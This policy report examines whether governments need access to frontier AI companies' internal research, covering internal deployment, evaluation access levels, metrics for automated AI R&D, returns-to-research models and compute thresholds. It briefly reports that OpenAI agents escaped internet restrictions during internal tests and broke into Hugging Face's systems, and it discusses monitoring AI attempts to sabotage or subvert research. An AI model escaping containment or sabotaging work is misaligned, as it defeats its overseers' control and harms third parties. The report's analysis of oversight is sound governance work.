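# Does policymaker access to frontier AI research matter for governing AI development?

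## What is access to frontier AI research, and why do governments ask for it?

Access to frontier AI research means that people outside an AI company can examine its most capable models, its research results, and how its staff build and use those models. Governments ask for it because they want to regulate a technology that a few companies develop in private. Researchers disagree about how much access a government needs, and about whether officials who get close to the companies regulate them better or worse.

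AI companies can use a new model internally for months before most legal duties apply to it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, finds signs in company documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also used internally before release. During such a period, the company's staff can use the model to help develop its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared four enacted or proposed US and EU frameworks as they stood in January 2026 and found that legal duties apply mainly once a system reaches outside users. However, laws in California and New York mention internal use and require large developers to summarise its risks every quarter. Pistillo considers it an open question whether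 the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. GPT-4, for example, was at the frontier in 2023 but is now far behind it.

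*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, a definition later writers adopted. An example is a coding agent that a developer's own engineers run on the company's private code. The internal version of a model can differ a good deal from the one customers later buy. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which company researchers use because they comply with any request. They also describe internal systems that may change experimental code or launch training runs. An outsider's findings about the public product may therefore not apply to the internal system.

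Automated AI R&D is AI research and development done partly or wholly by AI systems. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only one part of research.

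Recursive self-improvement occurs when the AI systems that do this work help build better ones, which then speed up the next round. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor. The successor would be better at finding such savings, and the company could use it almost at once, whereas a better chip design can't be used until a factory makes the chips. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this preliminary and in places mixed. Ideas may become harder to find, experiments may need more computing power than a company has, and some tasks may be hard to automate.

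Information asymmetry, where a regulated company knows much more about the risk than the regulator does, can make a rule ineffective. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and as Kwon and Casper point out, a system that never leaves the company produces no user complaints, press coverage or outside research to alert them.

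### How far access can go

Access comes in degrees, and the lowest is reading what companies publish. The main documents are system cards, which describe a model's properties and risks, and the companies' own safety policies. They show which tests the company ran and what it concluded. They rarely give the exact test conditions, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad results, as Brundage and colleagues note. Companies can also publish late or not at all. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

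Confidential reports, such as the quarterly summaries under the Californian and New York laws, can include details that a company would not show its competitors. An official who reads one of these summaries learns what the company believes about the risks of its internal systems, but does not receive the evaluation data behind that belief. As Kwon and Casper read the laws, neither includes a mechanism for independent verification.

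Testing a finished model gives outsiders their own evidence about it. Testers usually have black-box access, which means they send prompts through an API, a channel that lets outside programs query the model, and study the answers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that no set of prompts can cover everything a user might type, so the result depends on the testers' skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and a refusal can look like an inability. Testers also often have little time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

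Some of these limits disappear when the developer removes the safeguards. Testers can then query a helpful-only version, or switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, to get a better estimate of the most the model can do. They still see only outputs unless the developer also gives them access to the model's internals. With grey-box access, testers can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which gives a better estimate of rare behaviour than asking the same question many times. They can also retrain the model on their own data to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter the model's internal states. These methods can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses. They also expose more of the company's intellectual property, since testers can work out parts of the model's design from the probabilities.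 Even full access to the internals does not show what the company uses the model for.

Researchers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify seeing a model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses "grey-box access" to mean having the logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions without the underlying model. An official told that testers had "grey-box access" would therefore need to ask what they had access to.

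Employee-like access extends beyond the model to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work. An evaluator with this access can see what an internal agent has permission to do and whether anyone would notice it misbehaving. The terms of access can still limit the evaluator's work. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating an incident, they could not query the model involved. A more general difficulty, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, is confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system and training run.

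Informal briefings and hired insiders are hard to place on this scale. A briefing may tell an official about a company's plans long before any report does, but the company picks the subject and the official may receive nothing that can be checked. A government that hires a former employee gains someone who knows how the work is done and which questions to ask. That knowledge starts to go out of date once the person leaves the company, and confidentiality agreements may restrict how much of it they can share.

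### Access to what, and for whom

Discussions of access often run together four things that an outsider might reach.

| Access to | What the outsider can learn | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Models | How a system behaves under test | What staff use the system for |
| Research results | What internal experiments found, and what the next training run is likely to add | Whether managers act on the findings |
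| Company practices | Who approves internal use, which limits apply to AI agents, how staff handle warnings | How capable the next model will be |
| People | Doubts, plans and disagreements that no document records | Whether the account is complete |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outsider testing the model through an API could have discovered its skill at hacking, but would have learned little about the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and containment practices that let the agents out. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that such controls had received no meaningful independent scrutiny before the incident. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation by one component.

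It also matters who holds the access. Officials can look for themselves, as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do, or independent evaluators can look and report their findings. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise. They propose that the full audit report go to the company's board and executives, and only in some cases to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, would have evaluators take a concern to a government body when it is particularly serious or unresolved and the company's own oversight has failed to deal with it. Evaluators may therefore work inside a company for months while officials learn no more than the public does. Legal authority does not guarantee deeper access either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box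 Access* describes the external regulator as the typical black-box investigator after an incident, because anything deeper requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

### Early proposals for monitoring and reporting

Calls for government monitoring predate most of the concern about internal deployment. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was too ad hoc and too slow. They wanted permanent public programs to test products on the market, track benchmarks and publications, and measure who controls talent, data and computing power. As an example to follow, they cited a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed markedly between demographic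 groups. They predicted that without such work, information asymmetries would widen and policymakers would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry.

In a footnote, they explained that under their proposal governments would analyse what an ordinary customer could expect to see, and would not seek privileged access to company information.

Three years later, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), two of whose ten authors were from Google DeepMind, did ask for inside information. Developers would describe current and upcoming training runs only to governments. They would report risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would have to contribute reports to receive any. According to the paper, governments would need the security to protect the reports, the competence to understand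 them, the capacity and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially, all of which would take significant time and talent to build. By then governments had begun to ask for information. Some developers had promised the British government early or priority access to models, and an executive order from President Biden, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

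Current proposals differ considerably from the 2021 paper. Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote both that paper and Chan and colleagues' 22-author paper of September 2026. The later paper urges policymakers to consider mandatory reports on the automation of AI R&D and the placement of independent auditors or supervisors inside certain companies.

### Two opposed claims

Supporters of close access argue that governments cannot regulate AI development they do not know about. Transformer quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, as arguing that deliberative regulation is "simply impossible" if the public and many experts do not know what companies are building. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows that it exists.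 Kwon and Casper add that companies' internal use of AI shapes everything the public later encounters, because internal decisions determine which products appear and when. The case for access is stronger if AI progress outruns normal policymaking, as Chan and colleagues expect during an intelligence explosion. Governments would then have to prepare measures in advance and activate them when the evidence arrives, and much of that evidence exists only inside the companies. Other regulators already inspect more than finished products. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors at nuclear plants.

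The opposing view is that working closely with developers makes regulators dependent on them, and that sound rules need little inside knowledge. A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and an official who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Over time, the regulator may come to share the industry's view of what is normal and feasible, which is known as regulatory capture. People employed by frontier developers also helped write some of the papers in favor of more access. On this view, a legislature does better to keep its distance. Without understanding how the research is done, it can make developers liable for the harm they cause, or attach duties to something simple, such as the amount of computing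 power used in training.

The two claims conflict less than they first appear to. The argument from visibility shows that governments need certain facts, but mandatory reports can supply those facts without officials being close to the companies, provided someone can check the reports. The argument from dependence is most convincing when the technology to be regulated is on the market, as facial recognition was in 2021, and weakest for a model that only its developer uses. Even a simple threshold requires some inside information. Biden's order set its limit as a number of operations and relied on developers to report when they had crossed it.

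## What would a government need to know about automated AI research?

Knowing more about automated AI R&D helps a government only if the knowledge could change what it does. Suppose an intervention, such as limiting how fast companies automate their research, causes a loss of 10 but prevents a loss of 100 if the harm would otherwise occur. If officials put the chance of that harm at 5%, they should not intervene, because waiting has an expected loss of 5 and intervening has a certain loss of 10. With perfect information, they would intervene only in the 5% of cases where the harm was coming, and their expected loss would fall from 5 to 0.5, so the information is worth 4.5.

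| Chance of harm | Best choice without information | Expected cost without information | Expected cost with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | Intervene | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Information is most valuable when the probability of harm is 10%, because officials then expect to lose as much by waiting as by intervening. At 90%, they would intervene anyway, so information would only spare them an unnecessary intervention in the one case in ten where no harm was coming. A government with no power to intervene gains nothing at any probability, unless the information helps it obtain that power. Access therefore matters most to a government that can intervene but hasn't decided whether to.

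Real information is imperfect, which lowers these values by different amounts. Suppose company reports reveal the danger in half of the cases where it exists and never raise a false alarm. At a 10% chance of harm, the reports are worth 4.5, half as much as perfect information. At 90%, they are worth nothing, because the chance of harm after a reassuring report is still about 82% and the government would intervene anyway. A warning that arrives too late to act on counts as a missed case.

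Experts disagree enough about automated AI R&D that information about it matters. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from frontier developers, government, academia and civil society. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments should start preparing, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

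### Likelihood, onset and oversight

Chan, Winter and colleagues list visibility first among their priorities for policymakers, ahead of constraining an intelligence explosion and preparing society for one. They want governments to collect information on the likelihood and onset of an explosion, and on the oversight of the AI systems doing the research.

To judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, officials would need to know how far progress depends on computing power, data, long training runs and tasks that AI systems still can't do. To detect the start of one, they would need to know what share of research contributions come from AI systems and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. The authors concede that nobody has yet worked out exactly how to define an explosion in measurable terms. For oversight, officials would ask how a company decides to use its research agents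 more widely, which high-stakes decisions the agents take part in, who supervises them, and what has gone wrong.

These facts inform different decisions. Estimates of how likely an intelligence explosion is help a government decide whether to prepare emergency measures, and signs that one has begun help it decide when to use them. The usefulness of information about oversight depends less on any theory of how fast AI will improve. Even if no explosion occurs, this information can justify action against a company that lets AI agents launch training runs without review.

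### The returns to research effort

Much of the argument about likelihood concerns a single quantity, the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. It compares how much additional research labour speeds up progress with how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. A simple version of the model is

growth rate of A = c · L<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is the level of AI software, roughly how much a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra labour raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, while a lower value means that some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and c is a constant.

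L grows only as fast as companies can hire while people do the research, but after full automation it depends on A. If better software halves the computing power that an automated researcher needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore assume that L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Since r is λ divided by β, the exponent is positive when r is above 1, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. When r is 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

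Suppose β is 0.5. If r is 1.5, then λ is 0.75 and the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>0.25</sup>, so a tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.8. If r is 0.8, then λ is 0.4, the exponent is −0.1, and the same rise in A multiplies the growth rate by about 0.8. A moderate difference in r can therefore determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, even though AI systems do all the research in both cases.

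Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and arrived at central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress roughly triples in the first year and passes ten times today's within the following five months. At that point, what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks. Because most of the acceleration comes in those last five months, a government that receives quarterly summaries would have one or two reports in which to notice it.

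The data behind these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses anyone whose employer keeps their work secret. The 90% credible intervals (the ranges that contain r with 90% probability, if the model is right) run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. The historical figures also come from years when companies were adding computing power very fast, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Other errors may make them too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. Economists have tested models of this kind mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, and the models may fail at the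 speeds that matter here.

A separate objection is that the model above ignores researchers' need for computing power. A million automated researchers can propose many experiments, but the company can run only as many as its chips allow. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the limited available data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms would not remove the obstacle, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. It is unclear whether experiments need to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers have extrapolated successfully from very small ones.

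Developers can answer this better than outsiders because they can check how well their small experiments predicted the results of their large training runs. Estimating r more accurately also requires company data, especially on how each developer divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for the AI systems that do research.

### Would the data settle the argument?

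Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would settle in advance how fast progress will be. Workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups, and each could explain away the other's evidence. Those who expected slow progress might point out that AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, and those who expected fast progress could reply that the models just needed better software tools. The fast group could cite the growing share of research tasks that AI systems perform, but the slow group could answer that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

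Part of the disagreement concerns Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI reduces that time to zero, the project finishes at most twice as fast. Toner and colleagues describe one possible future for AI R&D in which such limits persist, and people stay closely involved because some of the work resists automation. In another, automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. In a third, progress is explosive because AI systems improve quickly enough to overcome each bottleneck in turn. All three are compatible with AI taking over more research tasks today.

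In the earlier example, a measurement that does not change the official's estimate has no value. The workshop's finding is an argument against collecting data in the hope of proving one theory right. It is a weaker argument against collecting data to detect an acceleration once it starts, because an official who sees progress double in speed does not need to know which theory predicted it. The workshop's participants still wanted better indicators.

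### What outsiders can see

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. The table sorts them by who can observe them.

| Metric | What outsiders can see | What only the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Benchmark scores of released models | Scores of models still in internal use |
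| Comparison of people, AI systems and mixed teams | Trials with released models, at considerable cost | Results on the company's own research |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage | Behaviour of released models under test | Behaviour during real research work |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | Estimates for the industry | The company's own efficiency gains and their causes |
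| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Headcount and hiring, partly from LinkedIn | Performance, salaries and computing budgets |
| Distribution of computing power | Rough estimates from spending | The split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers |
| Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Little | The exact share |
| Staff surveys and records of researchers' time | Whatever the company publishes | Full results by team |
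| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Whatever the company publishes | Actual practice, including exceptions |
| Tests of internal monitoring, defects in AI-written work, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whatever the company publishes | Detection rates, causes and near misses |

Benchmarks are the best-developed outside indicator, and they can give early warning because an AI system has to be capable of a task before a company can hand it over. However, they mostly cover software engineering. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or directing a research programme, which may be among the last tasks that AI systems take over. Benchmarks also become less informative as AI systems approach the maximum score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a test of reproducing published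 results on which scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. Anthropic also acknowledges there that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. A company has an interest in being seen as the authority on its own progress, but independent researchers have reached the same conclusion.

Outsiders can also follow data centres, prices and release dates. Data centres indicate how much computing power a company has, but not whether the company uses it to serve customers or to run research agents. Falling prices suggest that models are becoming more efficient. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a figure showing that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall. Chip rental prices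 may also be informative. Benjamin Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they would rise if algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips, and he thinks they might already be rising. Release dates reveal little unless officials also know when internal use began. Toner and colleagues rate the gap between internal use and release as one of the easier indicators to collect. A widening gap would suggest that a company is reserving its best research tool for its own use.

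### What only the companies know

Companies already record several of the most useful figures for their own accounts. One is computing's share of total R&D spending, which should rise as AI systems take over work from people. For example, if a developer spends $6 billion on computing power for research and $4 billion on staff and other costs, computing's share is 60%. If its computing spending doubles and its other costs stay the same, the share rises to 75%. The increase could mean that AI agents now do more of the research, but a larger training run or more expensive chips would have the same effect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how the developer divides its computing power among different uses. A shift towards internal agents, especially relative to serving customers, is a better sign of automation than growth in total computing power.

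Other information would require new record-keeping. To find out whether people still check AI-written work properly, a company would have to label that work, record who reviewed it, and count the defects found later. Counting attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour would require monitoring that catches them, and a low count could mean either good behaviour or poor monitoring. A list of what AI agents are permitted to do is much easier to produce, since the company must already decide whether an agent may change production code or start a training run. But the list may not reflect practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely and human approval can become a formality.

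Companies tend to be least willing to share the most informative figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power and the role of AI in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, because this information reveals resources and strategy to competitors. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for both, as well as for attempts at subversion and the share of spending that goes to computing, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets and might be enough to detect a general acceleration, but they would be less useful for identifying a single company whose oversight is failing.

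The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants most such figures made public and considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. But it opposes a legal mandate to publish them, and wants Congress to require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and how companies intend their models to behave. If publishing the figures that show an acceleration remains voluntary, a company can stop as soon as they become worrying.

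Even complete records have limits, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. The metrics may also track progress poorly. If AI systems do nearly everything except choose the direction of research, progress is still limited by people, and automating that last task could greatly accelerate it while barely changing the metrics. Companies may define terms differently, and officials can't easily check a company's figures about itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation for fear of government intervention. Toner and colleagues mention an incentive to overstate it, since impressive figures attract investors. Officials therefore can't correct for the bias without knowing which motive is stronger.

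### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's most quoted figure, that AI writes 80% of its approved code, measures the volume of code. Google put its share at 50% on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all give figures of 75% or more. Such figures overstate the effect on research if the code was quick to write anyway, or if checking it takes up the time people save. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

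In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, based on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its R&D work as of August. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the March figure as 1%, and describe this as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level supervision. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the definition is that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person could be correcting the work often, so "autonomously" may be too strong. The definition also does not require the supervisor to understand what they approve. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level that Anthropic calls "AI collaborates", but that category is so wide that it reveals little about who does the research.

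According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, OpenAI reports a different set of measures, including productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents by type of task, and how often agents succeed or need human help on tasks of different lengths. The rate of human help is probably the most informative for a government, because it shows where people are still needed. But it does not separate cases where a researcher steps in because they understand the code and see a mistake from cases where the program merely crashed. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure different things, so officials could not use the published numbers to tell which company is further along.

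Estimating how much a productivity gain speeds up AI progress is harder still. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the speed of overall progress through that channel. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, disputes this. A gain ten times larger than fourfold would mean researchers working about 40 times as fast, which, according to the post, would probably far more than double the speed of progress. The post's own guess is that the speed doubles once researchers work about five times as fast. An official who accepted the fourfold figure would still not know whether the gain had nearly doubled the speed of progress or hardly changed it.

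Some important company judgements rest on much less data. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated R&D was therefore very low. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this conclusion depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. The staff may well have been right, but a government relying on the conclusion would be relying on the impressions of 16 employees of the company it was trying to assess.

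### Has AI progress sped up?

Independent measurements do not yet show the acceleration that the companies' figures might suggest. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch's index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Todd explains that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024, so its finding is that progress has not sped up again since then, a period in which companies handed much more of their research to AI.

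*Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the two measurements may differ because Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. It also suggests that Mythos may be larger than its predecessors. In that case the jump came from extra computing power and may not last. Epoch's result deserves more weight on whether progress has already accelerated, because Epoch does not sell the models it scores.

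A steady trend is weaker evidence that automation has had no effect. In the model described earlier, growth slows as ideas become harder to find unless research labour keeps increasing, so AI systems might already be preventing a slowdown. An outside index also lags behind the models that companies use internally. IFP adds that even full automation might only sustain the current trend.

Officials would therefore want to know how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Citing their work, Chan, Winter and colleagues write that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer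 systems were probably approaching it. This is consistent with Epoch's index, since a threshold that nobody has crossed would not show up in the trend. How far away the threshold is depends on how companies divide their research spending, which they do not fully disclose.

### Deciding in advance what a number means

An official who received all of these figures would still need to know which values call for action. The companies have set some thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, happening in a single year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that would help every researcher as much, relative to 2024, as having a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said what level of its published automation metrics would trigger limits. For example, a rise in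 Claude's share of leading work from 26% to 50% would not by itself require anyone to respond.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not, work on it would pause until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release its work. The test would show whether people still understand the research they approve, though not how fast AI is improving, and it would not require an estimate of r.

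IFP proposes that CAISI consult companies and outside experts on thresholds before any acceleration begins. If one were crossed, the government would consider moving staff and computing power from automated R&D to safety work and wider use of existing AI. But in a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, respondents doubted that anyone could draw effective red lines for automated R&D. One warned that making a line more concrete makes it less relevant to the risk of an intelligence explosion.

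## How well has policy made outside the companies anticipated AI progress?

Anyone who sets a threshold in advance is making a forecast, because the threshold only works if crossing it still means the same thing years later. European and Californian legislators have made such forecasts about computing power, and outside researchers have made many about what AI systems will be able to do. Both groups have made large errors, as have the people who run the companies, although their public predictions are harder to score.

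### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that governments face with any new technology. Early on, they can change the technology easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify stepping in. By the time they can see the harms, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a government could keep AI agents out of payment systems before banks adopt them, but it would have little evidence that the agents cause damage. Once thousands of banks rely on them, that evidence may exist, but removing the agents would disrupt payments.

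Collingridge proposed ways to manage the dilemma, such as keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerate errors, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with these proposals. The proposals all make mistakes easier to correct, so governments need less foresight. Access to the companies could help in another way, by giving governments knowledge earlier. However, the knowledge Collingridge found missing was about a technology's effects on society, and a developer's records are mostly about the technology itself.

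*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines a related problem, the "pacing problem," as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. This calls for a different remedy from the dilemma, which is about knowledge, because a legislature might know exactly what is coming and still take years to act.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes the EU's AI Act as an attempt at future-proof regulation. But when the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it had no chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series; the Council and Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The omission was a failure of foresight but hardly one of access, since OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to customers since 2020.

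The later delays had other causes. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would help companies comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late, and the Act will not take full effect until August 2028. Closer contact with frontier developers would probably not have sped up the standards bodies' work.

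*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology and should build expertise before they regulate. One of its examples is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Another is the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall. The industry grew by roughly 25% a year, enough to multiply its size more than ninefold in ten years.

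A few failures chosen to support an argument do not show how often policy fails, and some early rules have lasted. In 1990 Britain banned researchers from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, about 25 years before anyone came close to that limit. Legislators were concerned with how far an embryo had developed, which the number of days measures well. Computing power measures what an AI model can do much less directly.

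### What the compute thresholds assumed

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

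A developer can estimate the number of operations in two ways. One uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the EU's threshold. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that developers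 report both estimates, because a large gap between them may indicate a false report.

Legislators who choose such a number assume that models trained with more computing power are more capable. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably picked 10<sup>25</sup> to cover models as capable as the most advanced at the time of drafting. But the computing power used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months, and a threshold set at the frontier would by then cover models trained with a tenth of the frontier's computing power.

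Gains in efficiency have the opposite effect. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2025, far below the threshold. A regulator who wants to follow the frontier must therefore keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability must keep lowering it. Erben and colleagues ask which of these the EU wants, a policy question that a better view of the companies' research would not answer.

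### Reasoning models and GPT-5

In 2024 developers found a way to make models more capable without much larger training runs. They trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models learn to do this in post-training, which follows pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text. Previously, most developers had used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on improved post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the older methods. If computing power falls in the same proportion as total spending, a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>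 operations shrinks to 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just below the EU's threshold.

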